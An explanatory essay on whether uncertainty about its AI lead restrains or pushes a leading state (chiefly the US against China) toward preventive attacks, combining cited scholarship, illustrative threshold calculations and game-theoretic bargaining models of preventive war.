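# Does uncertainty about its own lead restrain an AI leader from preemptive action?

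## What it means to be unsure of one's own lead

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may see reasons to sabotage, threaten or attack a rival before the rival catches up, but it will seldom know exactly how far ahead it is. Some scholars and policy analysts expect this uncertainty to hold the leading state back, while others expect it to push that state into acting early. Nearly everyone who writes about the problem has the United States and China in mind, though it could arise for any leading state.

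Suppose a president's advisers report an AI lead of about six months. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave that figure for the American lead over China in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The president could order a cyberattack on the rival's data centres, threaten force unless the rival halts its most advanced projects, or go to war. The president could also take no hostile action and trust the country's companies to stay ahead. Six months leaves little time to decide, and the estimate is uncertain. At the event where Sullivan spoke, Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead on the best models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

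### The terms

A *lead* is how far one side's AI is ahead of a rival's. Analysts usually express it as the number of months the rival would need to reach the same level. The *leader* is the state in front, and the *rival* is the state it fears will catch up. The same number of months can mean different gaps in ability, because how much progress a laboratory makes in a month varies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from systems well beyond it.

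*Preemptive action* here means any hostile step that a leader takes early to keep or use its lead, from covert sabotage and ultimatums to war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations, coercive threats and information warfare among the possible means. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power stations, the AI models themselves or the people who build them.

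Most of these acts would not be preemptive in the strict sense. RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), written for the US Air Force, distinguishes two motives for attacking early. A state *preempts* when it believes that an enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. It makes a *preventive attack* when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects military power to shift in the enemy's favour. The monograph's main example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and its main example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. Under international law, a truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. An AI leader that bombed a rival's data centres to stop it from catching up would be attacking preventively, because training a better model does not mean the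 rival is about to attack.

*Haste* means that a state speeds up its own development or deployment at the expense of safety in order to be first, without attacking anyone. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 volume, sees haste already among companies. Some had once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks. An unsure leader might respond to its doubt with haste and never consider a strike, so evidence about haste is not necessarily evidence about attack.

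Two levels of future AI matter to the argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Writers define these terms differently. Mueller counts a system as AGI only if it can also improve itself. In the same book, Sarah Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected a version confined to computer work by the end of 2027. An adviser who promises AGI six months before the rival therefore has to say which kind of AGI they mean.

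Such a lead seems worth fighting over because it could bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 for advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis.

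### What a leader may not know

The most obvious doubt is about how capable the rival is now. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed performance comparable to that of the best American models. A joint assessment by the American and British governments concluded that K3 was likely closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). That disagreement was over a model that anyone can download and examine, and a leader has to guess at whatever the rival hasn't released. Unlike planes and missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and much of the progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot inspect.

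Even a leader that knew exactly how far ahead it was today would not know how fast the gap was closing. In July 2026, the American AI company Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were catching up rapidly through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). McGuire described a steadier gap that month, saying that China was not falling further behind and was using every avenue to stay around six to eight months back. The trend is hard to judge partly because it depends on what the rival wants. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach AGI first, and count on putting the technology to better use.

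The gap might also widen. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, because each improvement in its AI would speed up the next. If that is right, a lead that has held steady at six months could become enormous, and the leader could not foresee this from the flat trend.

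A leader may also be unsure what its technical lead is worth militarily. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. On this view, automated research makes the lead insurmountable, and the leader then uses it to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberweapons until it can disarm every opponent with little loss to itself. A rival view, which they call the "replacement doctrine", holds that AI will take over much human work but won't give any one country the means to prevail over all the others.

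James Fearon, a political scientist with a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike against a nuclear power reliable. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in the real world, and the defender could respond with decoys, random dispersal and other ways of delivering its weapons. A state with a second-strike force (nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate) would remain extremely hard to conquer or coerce, however rich or inventive its opponent became. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how Washington could lower the risk of preventive war, cites Coates's related conclusion that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz adds that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq,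 and failed in all three. These arguments do not rule out a decisive advantage from superintelligence, which nobody has observed, but they do mean that a leader cannot infer its military position from test scores.

Finally, a leader may doubt that an attack would work, or fear that the victim would retaliate. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that even states with strong cyber forces have found it hard to do severe damage to a chosen target, and that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in open war. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and Iran was a far weaker target than China would be. Physical strikes also risk war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war against a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they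 allow that either might take the risk if it saw the other about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

These doubts can favor either restraint or preemption. If the rival's level is uncertain, the rival may be further behind than estimated, which would let the leader relax, or almost level, which would leave the leader little time and perhaps no advantage to use. A leader unsure of the trend faces a similar split, but a lead that is about to widen gives it a reason to wait even if it means to act eventually. Doubt about military value makes an attack less attractive but also makes being overtaken less frightening, so its net effect is not obvious.

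Doubt about whether an attack would succeed comes closest to simply restraining a leader, but its effect depends on how much the attack would demand of the attacker. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI targets would need very small investments, and that poor odds are not much of a reason to forgo such an attack. A bombing campaign always demands a lot, but malicious code that nobody traces to its author might not.

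### Two opposed claims

One claim is that a leader unsure of its margin will not gamble on it. Attacking a nuclear power could end in catastrophe, so a government would want very good grounds for doing so, and widely varying guesses about a rival's software are not good enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The 2006 RAND monograph argues more generally that the less certain it is that an enemy will attack if left alone, the less weight a state should give to the advantage of striking first. It finds that leaders readily turn to deterrence instead when the threat is fairly uncertain and the advantage modest. Eric Drexler, in *Don't Bet the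 Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, goes further and treats lasting uncertainty as a reason for rival powers to cooperate.

Officials may also show restraint because they do not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think that officials with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Such officials would leave the rival alone without having weighed the danger against the risk of acting, and they might abandon that restraint after a convincing demonstration.

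The opposite claim is that a leader who doubts its lead will fear being overtaken, and that this fear will drive it to attack. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes preventive attack as striking a growing rival to avoid the "mere possibility" that it will one day be strong enough to pose a great danger. On this account, the attacker acts without waiting for proof. The article traces the impulse back to the Peloponnesian War and finds that the same conditions have recurred since: shifting power, fear of the future, and forceful warnings of a terrible fate unless the state acts.

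Mateusz argues that a state that is not sufficiently certain of winning the AI race does best to eliminate its rival before the rival gains decisive strategic advantage. This can hold even for a state that thinks it is more likely to win, because attacking drives its remaining chance of losing towards zero. The argument depends on the size of the stakes, since even a small chance of losing could look intolerable if losing meant living under the rival's rule for good. Kreps likewise writes that ambiguity about a rival can make it rational to strike sooner. But Mateusz doubts that the United States would act on this incentive, given that it did not launch a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

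Both claims assume a leader that is unsure of its lead. They differ on which mistake the leader fears more, starting a disastrous conflict with a rival that was never going to overtake it or waiting until the rival already has. The RAND monograph ranks the decision to strike first among the most difficult when the expected advantage is large but the threat is uncertain, which is roughly the position of a leader who believes in the dominance doctrine. Both claims may also be true, but of different acts. A government could be unwilling to bomb a data centre and still approve a covert attempt to corrupt the models inside it.

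### Why being ahead is different

Much of the recent writing focuses on the state that is behind. Mueller thinks a preventive attack might be especially likely when a competitor appears to be on track to win, and adds only afterward that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask whether states would go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves or deny them to others. Being behind and being ahead should be treated separately. A state that is behind watches a rival approach the power to dominate it, and may see few ways to protect itself other than attacking. The leader is not losing yet, and it can develop AI faster, guard its chips and models, or rely on deterrence. According to the RAND monograph, powerful states generally have less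 need of first strikes because they can deal with most threats by other means.

On the other hand, the leader's opportunity to act may not last. IAPS expects that a side with a large enough lead in AI could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development, and Mateusz expects the chance to do anything like this to be brief. The leader would be relying on its lead to protect its position, so if it overestimates its margin, it may launch an attack that it lacks the means to finish. A state that is behind would attack with the forces it already has, so it mainly needs to know how close the leader is to winning.

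A leader also has to consider that its rival may attack first out of desperation. If the leader believed such an attack was imminent, its own strike would be preemptive in the strict sense. A leader with enough doubt about its margin may not be sure that it is ahead at all, and could then start to reason like a state that is behind.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. A worked calculation can show which doubts ought to change a leader's choice, but not how real governments choose. Bargaining models add a rival that also reasons, and race models add pressure to hurry; the results of both depend on what they assume each side knows. Cold War archives record what American leaders believed about their own lead and what they did with it, but they cover very few cases. Attacks on suspected nuclear programmes provide more cases, though the analogy to AI is loose. Measurements of the present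 gap between the United States and China indicate how much doubt a leader would face. Scenario studies and war games let people make the choice themselves, but under invented conditions.

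## When doubt should change a leader's choice: a worked calculation

A small calculation can show how a government's doubt about its lead should affect its decision whether to attack a rival. Suppose a leader is considering an open attack on its rival's data centres, and the attack will succeed only if the true lead is at least 12 months. Success is worth 100 points to the leader, failure is worth −300, and waiting is worth 0. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how long a lead such an attack would need, or whether any lead would be enough.

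If the chance of success is *p*, attacking is worth 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 0 only when *p* exceeds 300/400, or 0.75. In general:

threshold = (loss from failure + value of waiting) / (gain from success + loss from failure)

"Waiting" here stands for the best alternative to attack. A real government has several, as President Kennedy did in the Berlin crisis of 1961.

An attack can therefore offer the best chance of winning and still be a bad bet. In a 2009 report for President Obama, General Stanley McChrystal wrote that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that the report did not address whether the better odds justified the cost.

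Nuclear strategists used thresholds of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. In his RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960) defined the Soviet Union's "critical risk" as the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals what they would lose by striking first divided by what they would lose by being struck, both compared with no war. If those losses were 50 and 100, the critical risk would be 0.5. If American forces were so vulnerable that the Soviets would lose only 10 by striking first, it would fall to 0.1, and even an ambiguous warning might justify an attack.

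Ellsberg analysed preemption in the strict sense, where the unknown is whether the opponent is about to attack. An AI leader is mainly uncertain whether its own attack would work, but the arithmetic is similar. Ellsberg called his scheme at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not expect anything so simple to provide answers.

### The same doubt, opposite effects

Suppose that the leader's best estimate of its lead is 15 months and that its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. If the standard deviation is 3 months, the lead is probably between 12 and 18 months. The chance that it is at least 12 months, which is the chance that an attack succeeds, is 0.84, so the leader should attack. If the standard deviation is 9 months, the likely range is 6 to 24 months and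 the chance of success drops to 0.63, so the leader should hold. The best estimate is the same in both cases, so the leader holds in the second only because it is less certain. The better choice changes from attacking to holding when the standard deviation reaches about four and a half months.

Suppose the leader has a weapon that loses only 25 points if it fails, such as malicious code that is hard to trace. The threshold for attacking falls to 25/125, or 0.20. Suppose too that the best estimate of the lead is only 9 months, less than the 12 that success requires. With a standard deviation of 3 months, the chance of success is 0.16 and the leader should hold. With a standard deviation of 9 months, the chance is 0.37 and the leader should attack. Here doubt favors attacking because it raises the chance that the lead is at least 12 months.

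If waiting has a fixed value, the effect of doubt depends on whether the leader's estimated lead exceeds the required lead and whether the threshold for acting exceeds one half. More doubt moves the chance of success towards one half, which lowers it if the estimated lead is sufficient and raises it if not. Doubt can therefore restrain a leader only when its lead looks sufficient and the threshold is above one half, meaning failure would lose more than success would gain. It can encourage a leader only when the lead looks insufficient and the threshold is below one half. Otherwise, doubt doesn't change the choice. A saboteur whose lead looks sufficient acts however unsure it is, and a leader whose lead looks insufficient always holds back from an attack that would bring heavy losses if it failed.

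A six-month lead, the figure Jake Sullivan gave for the United States, would be insufficient by this invented standard. With that lead, no amount of doubt would justify the open attack if waiting were safe, but a standard deviation above about seven months would justify the sabotage.

Doubt about how long a lead the attack requires has the same effect as doubt about the lead itself. The confident leader estimates its lead at 15 months, with a standard deviation of 3. If the required lead is also uncertain, with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of 6, and the two errors are independent, the chance of success falls from 0.84 to 0.67, and the leader should hold. A government could therefore know almost exactly how far ahead it was and still have good reason not to attack, because it did not know whether that lead was long enough.

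### When waiting is dangerous

The calculation so far has assumed that the leader loses nothing by waiting, which leaves out the main reason for attacking early. In the open attack, the leader's estimate of its lead has a mean of 15 months and a standard deviation of 9. Assume now that the rival will overtake the leader if the true lead is 3 months or less, and that the leader would then lose 600. The chance of such a short lead is 0.09, so waiting is worth about −55, and the threshold for attacking drops to 0.61. The chance of success is still 0.63, so the leader who held back before should now attack.

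Attacking is worth about −48 and holding is slightly worse, so the leader attacks even though it expects to lose either way. If the loss from being overtaken were less than about 525, the leader would hold. If it were 3,000, the threshold would fall to 0.07, and the leader would attack at almost any odds. A leader that thinks being overtaken would mean living permanently under its rival's rule might well put the loss that high.

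With a costly wait, the effect of doubt can also reverse as the doubt grows:

| Case | Mean lead (months) | Standard deviation | Chance of success | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack, safe to wait | 15 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Attack |
| Open attack, safe to wait | 15 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.75 | Hold |
| Cheap sabotage, safe to wait | 9 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Hold |
| Cheap sabotage, safe to wait | 9 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.20 | Sabotage |
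| Open attack, dangerous to wait | 15 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Attack |
| Open attack, dangerous to wait | 15 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.72 | Hold |
| Open attack, dangerous to wait | 15 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.61 | Attack |

In the last three rows, moderate doubt makes the attack look unreliable while being overtaken still looks very unlikely, so the leader does not attack. Greater doubt makes being overtaken a serious possibility, and the leader attacks.

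This result assumes that even a failed attack would set the rival back enough to keep it from overtaking the leader. The assumption is needed because any lead short enough for the rival to overtake is also too short for the attack to succeed. If the rival would recover and overtake anyway, the leader would lose the 600 whether or not it attacked, so the threshold would return to 0.75 and the leader should hold.

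Fear of losing the race is therefore not enough to justify an attack. The attack must also gain the leader time in cases where its rival is nearly level. This is a problem for Mateusz's argument that a worried state can drive its chance of losing towards zero by striking first. The political scientist Jack Levy similarly argues in *Preventive War* that the benefit of a limited strike may be too temporary to be worth the risk if the adversary can rebuild within a few years.

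### What better intelligence would change

Suppose a spy could tell the leader its exact lead. With a standard deviation of 9 months and no danger in waiting, the leader considering an open attack would never attack without the spy. With the spy, it would attack whenever its lead was at least 12 months, which is 63% of cases. The saboteur with the same standard deviation would always act without the spy, but would act in only 37% of cases with the spy. The information gains the open attacker an average of 63 points and the saboteur 16, but it makes the open attacker more dangerous to its rival and the saboteur less dangerous.

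The leader that fears being overtaken would attack in 72% of cases if it knew its exact lead, compared with 100% if it did not. This assumes that a failed attack still gains it time. It would refrain only when its lead was between 3 and 12 months, which is too short for an attack to succeed but long enough to keep it safe from being overtaken.

Real intelligence would be less exact. Suppose it cut the standard deviation from 9 months to 3. The findings would also move the best estimate up or down, so the leader would not just become the confident leader with a mean of 15. Averaged over the possible findings, the first leader would attack in about 55% of cases and the saboteur in about 48%. Imperfect intelligence would therefore have most of the effect of perfect knowledge.

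A leader's advisers may also know less than they think. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

If judgements about an attack were as miscalibrated as the officials' estimates, correcting for overconfidence would restrain a leader considering the open attack but encourage one considering the sabotage. A stated 90% chance clears the threshold for the open attack, but the corrected 57% does not. A stated 10% chance is too low to justify the sabotage, but the corrected 32% is high enough.

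The officials answered the survey quickly, and most of the questions were about current facts, so a formal intelligence estimate might do better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites an earlier study that found Canadian intelligence forecasts underconfident. Overconfidence also seems fairly easy to reduce, since two minutes of training produced a significant improvement.

How advisers express doubt matters too. In survey experiments with 407 national security professionals, Friedman and colleagues found that people were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, when probabilities were given as numbers rather than words. A president who hears "63%" may be more cautious than one who hears "likely". But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least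 accurate.

### Waiting in order to learn

The threshold rule treats the attack as a choice between now and never. If the leader can wait, learn more and still attack later, it should sometimes hold back even when its chance of success is above the threshold.

Economists call the benefit of such a delay quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If an owner waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields a total benefit of 320, while clearing it late yields 140. If it proves to be worth little, clearing it late still yields 140, while preserving it yields 60. An owner who commits at the start cannot choose the better option in each case.

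War is harder to reverse than clearing a forest, so the same reasoning ought to apply to an AI leader. Take the confident leader again, whose estimated lead has a mean of 15 months and a standard deviation of 3, and who faces no danger in waiting. Attacking now is worth 36.5. If the leader could wait without loss until it learned its exact lead, it would attack only when it was going to succeed, and waiting would be worth 84.1. It should therefore wait, even though its chance of success already exceeds the threshold.

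The benefit of waiting, 47.6 points, comes entirely from what the leader expects to learn. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that, for an all-or-nothing choice, this kind of option value can never exceed the value of the information. The OECD chapter also notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A leader whose spies have no chance of getting into the rival's laboratories cannot justify waiting on these grounds.

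The lead may also shrink while the leader waits. If it shrinks by three months, the chance that at least 12 months remain falls to one half. Waiting is then worth 50, still more than attacking at once. If it shrinks by six months, waiting is worth only 16, and the leader should attack now. The break-even loss is about four months if the leader has perfect information at the end of the wait, and smaller if the information is poorer. Uncertainty normally favours delay, but Tan (2025) observes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

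The OECD chapter discusses a similar difficulty with climate policy. Postponing action avoids spending money that cannot be recovered but allows irreversible warming. An AI leader might face the same problem, since it could not undo a war or a rival's rise to a decisive strategic advantage. Option value favours restraint when intelligence improves faster than the lead shrinks. The case for waiting is even stronger if automated research is making the lead grow. Three extra months would raise the value of waiting to 98.

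### Leaders who do not follow the calculation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered why an organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to take control of the world. One reason is that power has diminishing returns. A state will typically not risk losing all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding it tenfold. A leader that cares less about additional power has less to gain from attacking. If success were worth 50 instead of 100, the chance of success needed to justify the open attack would rise from 0.75 to 0.86, and even the confident leader, with a chance of 0.84, would hold back.

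Bostrom also doubted that human leaders always maximise expected value. They may settle for an outcome that is good enough, obey a moral prohibition regardless of the consequences, or act according to the role they think they have. A president who believes that the United States does not start wars has no threshold for starting one, whatever the intelligence estimate.

Confusion can have a similar effect. Even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and Bostrom thought that knowing this tends to discourage people from irreversible, unprecedented acts that break norms. Conspirators also worry that a smaller group among them will seize power once they have won.

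Finally, a leader may hold back because using its advantage would do too much harm. Bostrom argued that even while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, trying to conquer the world through nuclear war would have brought almost unthinkable losses. But he expected this restraint to weaken as technology improved. A country that could disarm every other without killing anyone would find a first strike much more tempting. Overall, he thought a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use that advantage. Mateusz is less sure that superior technology lets a power dominate others with little harm. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only stone-age tools, but outsiders have found no morally acceptable way to impose their will on them.

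Bostrom considered an organisation that already has a decisive advantage and could use it to gain more. A leader that fears being overtaken is trying to avoid a loss, so some of these reasons for restraint may not apply to it. Levy cites evidence that people take more risk when they face losses, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep their current positions. Levy's example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. The implication for AI is less clear, because waiting is also a gamble. In the calculation above, waiting usually loses nothing and occasionally loses 600, so a leader drawn to risk might prefer to wait. Levy's evidence suggests leaders will attack mainly when decline looks certain.

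Domestic politics, however, may discourage an attack. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it "most uncharacteristic of politicians" to gamble at unlimited stakes for a speculative long-term gain. A president suffers the political damage from a war immediately but can leave the harm from delay to a successor. If the president in the third case counted only half the loss from being overtaken, the threshold would rise from 0.61 to 0.68, and the president would not attack.

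People also respond to poorly known probabilities differently from well-known ones. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that in highly ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. This tendency favors restraint in a leader who worries mostly about a failed attack. The confident leader, for example, would hold if it treated its 0.84 chance of success as 0.74. But for a leader preoccupied with being overtaken, the worst outcome comes from waiting, so the same tendency would make attack more attractive.

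A government that would never use a decisive advantage may still have trouble convincing its rivals of this before it has one. *Demonstrating Restraint* models this problem as a series of signalling games, in which a state developing powerful AI tries to show that it would respect its rival's sovereignty, so that the rival does not attack first out of fear. When the rival can attack first, the leader's own odds and payoffs are not enough to determine what it should do.

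## Bargaining models of preventive war under imperfect information

A rival that expects an attack can strike first, but it can also offer concessions, hide its progress, or open its facilities to show that it poses no threat. Political scientists and economists, most of them thinking of nuclear weapons, have modelled preventive war as a game in which two states each reason about what the other will do. In some of these models, doubt about a rival starts a war that both sides would rather have avoided, while in others it delays an attack, perhaps indefinitely.

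### Why states fight instead of making a deal

Two states that fight both end up worse off than if they had agreed on the same outcome beforehand, because war is costly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from agreeing. Suppose the total at stake is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B. A then expects *p* − *c*A from fighting and will accept any larger share. B will concede any share up to *p* + *c*B. Both prefer any deal between those limits to war. In Fearon's example, two players dividing $100 can each choose to pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

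The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI leader thinks it would win with probability 0.7, its rival puts the leader's chance at only 0.45, and war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the stake. The leader wants at least 0.6 of the stake, but the rival will concede at most 0.55, so they cannot make a deal. This happens whenever the leader's estimate of its chance exceeds the rival's estimate of that chance by more than the combined damage from war, which here is 0.2.

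Doubt that both sides share does not narrow the range of deals they would accept. If the leader and the rival both thought that the leader's chance of winning might be anything from 0.4 to 1, with an average of 0.7, both would accept any deal between 0.6 and 0.8, just as if they were sure of the 0.7. Shared doubt may even make war less attractive. Fearon notes that when total victory and total defeat both become more likely, states that care most about survival have more reason to avoid fighting.

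Rational states that disagree could in principle compare what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Russia therefore refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

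Uncertainty about a rival's cost of war can also lead to war. Suppose both sides agree that the leader would win with probability 0.7 and that war would cost the leader 0.1. The rival will concede up to 0.8 of what is in dispute if war would cost it 0.1, and everything if war would cost it 0.3. The leader can safely demand 0.8. If it demands everything, it gets 1 if the rival yields and an expected 0.6 if they fight, so demanding everything is better when the rival is more likely than not to yield. A leader who knew the rival's cost would demand the most the rival would concede, and there would be no war. Uncertainty about that cost therefore encourages ultimatums, even from a leader who would much rather have the safe deal than fight.

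Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that explanations based on private information reverse the role of uncertainty in some wars. British leaders in the 1930s did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and made larger and larger concessions while they found out. War came once they were fairly sure that nothing they could accept would satisfy him, so better information helped to bring on a war that doubt had delayed.

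### When power is about to shift

War can also break out between states that agree on all the facts. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. This *commitment problem* may lead the declining state to fight while it still can.

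Powell gives the condition under which it will. The rising state can concede everything today, but tomorrow it will demand whatever its new strength entitles it to. If the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting, today's concessions cannot make up for tomorrow's losses. When both states are patient, the declining state attacks if

shift in the rising state's chance of winning > share destroyed by war / (1 − share destroyed by war)

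If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning must rise by more than 0.25 to trigger preventive war. An AI leader would then tolerate a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, but not a sudden rise to 0.5. The shift must also be rapid, because a slow one leaves time to adjust the deal.

Both sides in this model know the balance of power, and Fearon argues that preventive war happens partly because they agree about it. The declining state fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. An AI leader could reason the same way about a rival that had no plans to attack anyone.

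Powell argues that two states could award even an indivisible prize, as decisive strategic advantage may seem to be, by a lottery with the same odds as a war. Both would avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is again commitment, since the loser of the lottery would have no reason to respect the result.

### Hidden arming

In these models each side can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state that might be arming in secret. The game has two players, a target and a potential attacker, and proceeds in five steps:

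1. The target decides whether to pay for new weapons, which will be ready in the next period.
2. The attacker receives a report. If the target is arming, the report reveals this with a certain probability. If the target is not arming, the report never accuses it falsely.
3. The attacker either goes to war or offers the target a share of the stake.
4. The target accepts or rejects the offer.
5. If there was no war and the target armed, its weapons arrive and it can demand a larger share.

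The attacker will consider war only if the target's arming would cost it more than war would. The target will consider arming only if the larger share is worth more than the weapons cost. When both conditions hold, the outcome depends on how good the reports are. If the attacker can always see arming, the target knows that weapons would bring an attack before they were ready, so it does not buy them and there is no war. The detection need not be perfect. Debs and Monteiro show that the target is deterred whenever

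chance of escaping detection × value of arming ≤ cost of arming

Suppose that arming would shift 0.4 of the stake from the attacker to the target, that war would cost the two sides 0.2 in all, and that the weapons would cost 0.1. The target is deterred if the attacker has at least a 75% chance of detecting arming. With poorer detection, neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the attacker always trusted a clean report, the target would arm and hope to escape notice, and the attacker should then not trust clean reports. If the attacker always ignored clean reports and attacked, the target would never arm, and the attacks would be pointless. In equilibrium the target arms some of the time, and the attacker sometimes attacks after a clean report. Applying their formulas to these numbers gives:

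| Chance of detecting arming | Target arms | Attack after a clean report | Overall chance of war | Share of wars against a target that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The target in these wars may be innocent but cannot prove it. If the attacker has a 50% chance of detecting arming, there is still an even chance that the target is arming after a clean report. The expected loss from leaving it alone is then half of 0.4, or 0.2, which equals the cost of war, so the attacker is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Better intelligence steadily reduces the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. But because it leads the attacker to rely more on clean reports, it also makes the target more likely to arm, until detection becomes good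 enough to deter arming altogether.

Debs and Monteiro also analyse a longer game in which a war only delays the target's arming. When detection is too poor to deter the target, a patient attacker goes to war only if the delay is long enough to make up for the losses from fighting, and otherwise lets the target arm. If the attacker would lose 0.02 of the stake in every period once the target armed, and 0.2 once by going to war, the war must set the target back by more than nine periods. The attacker could instead offer the target concessions not to arm, but the larger the concessions, the more tempting it becomes to disarm the target by force and concede nothing. Even very patient states may be unable to sustain such a deal.

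### Inspection and false alarms

Unlike the target in that model, the target in Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's (2017) *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* can prove its innocence by opening its facilities. One kind of state would accept inspection to prevent an attack. Another would rather be attacked than inspected, perhaps because admitting weakness would embolden its enemies. The attacker does not know which kind it faces. If the state refuses inspection, the attacker has only an intelligence signal about whether the state has a bomb, and that signal can be wrong either way.

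In the example, the attacker gets 1 if the builder has no bomb and is not attacked, 0.7 if it destroys a bomb, 0.2 if it attacks a builder that has no bomb, and 0 if it leaves the builder with a bomb. The builder gets 1 if it has a bomb and is not attacked, 0.15 if it has no bomb and is not attacked, 0.1 if it has no bomb and is attacked, and 0 if it loses a bomb to an attack. The builder has a 90% chance of being the type that always refuses inspection, and the signal is right 80% of the time.

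In equilibrium, a state that accepts inspection is safe from attack. A state that refuses builds a bomb with probability 0.82. The attacker always attacks after a "bomb" signal and 37.5% of the time after a "no bomb" signal. The attacker may therefore attack a state that refused inspection but built nothing, even after a correct "no bomb" signal.

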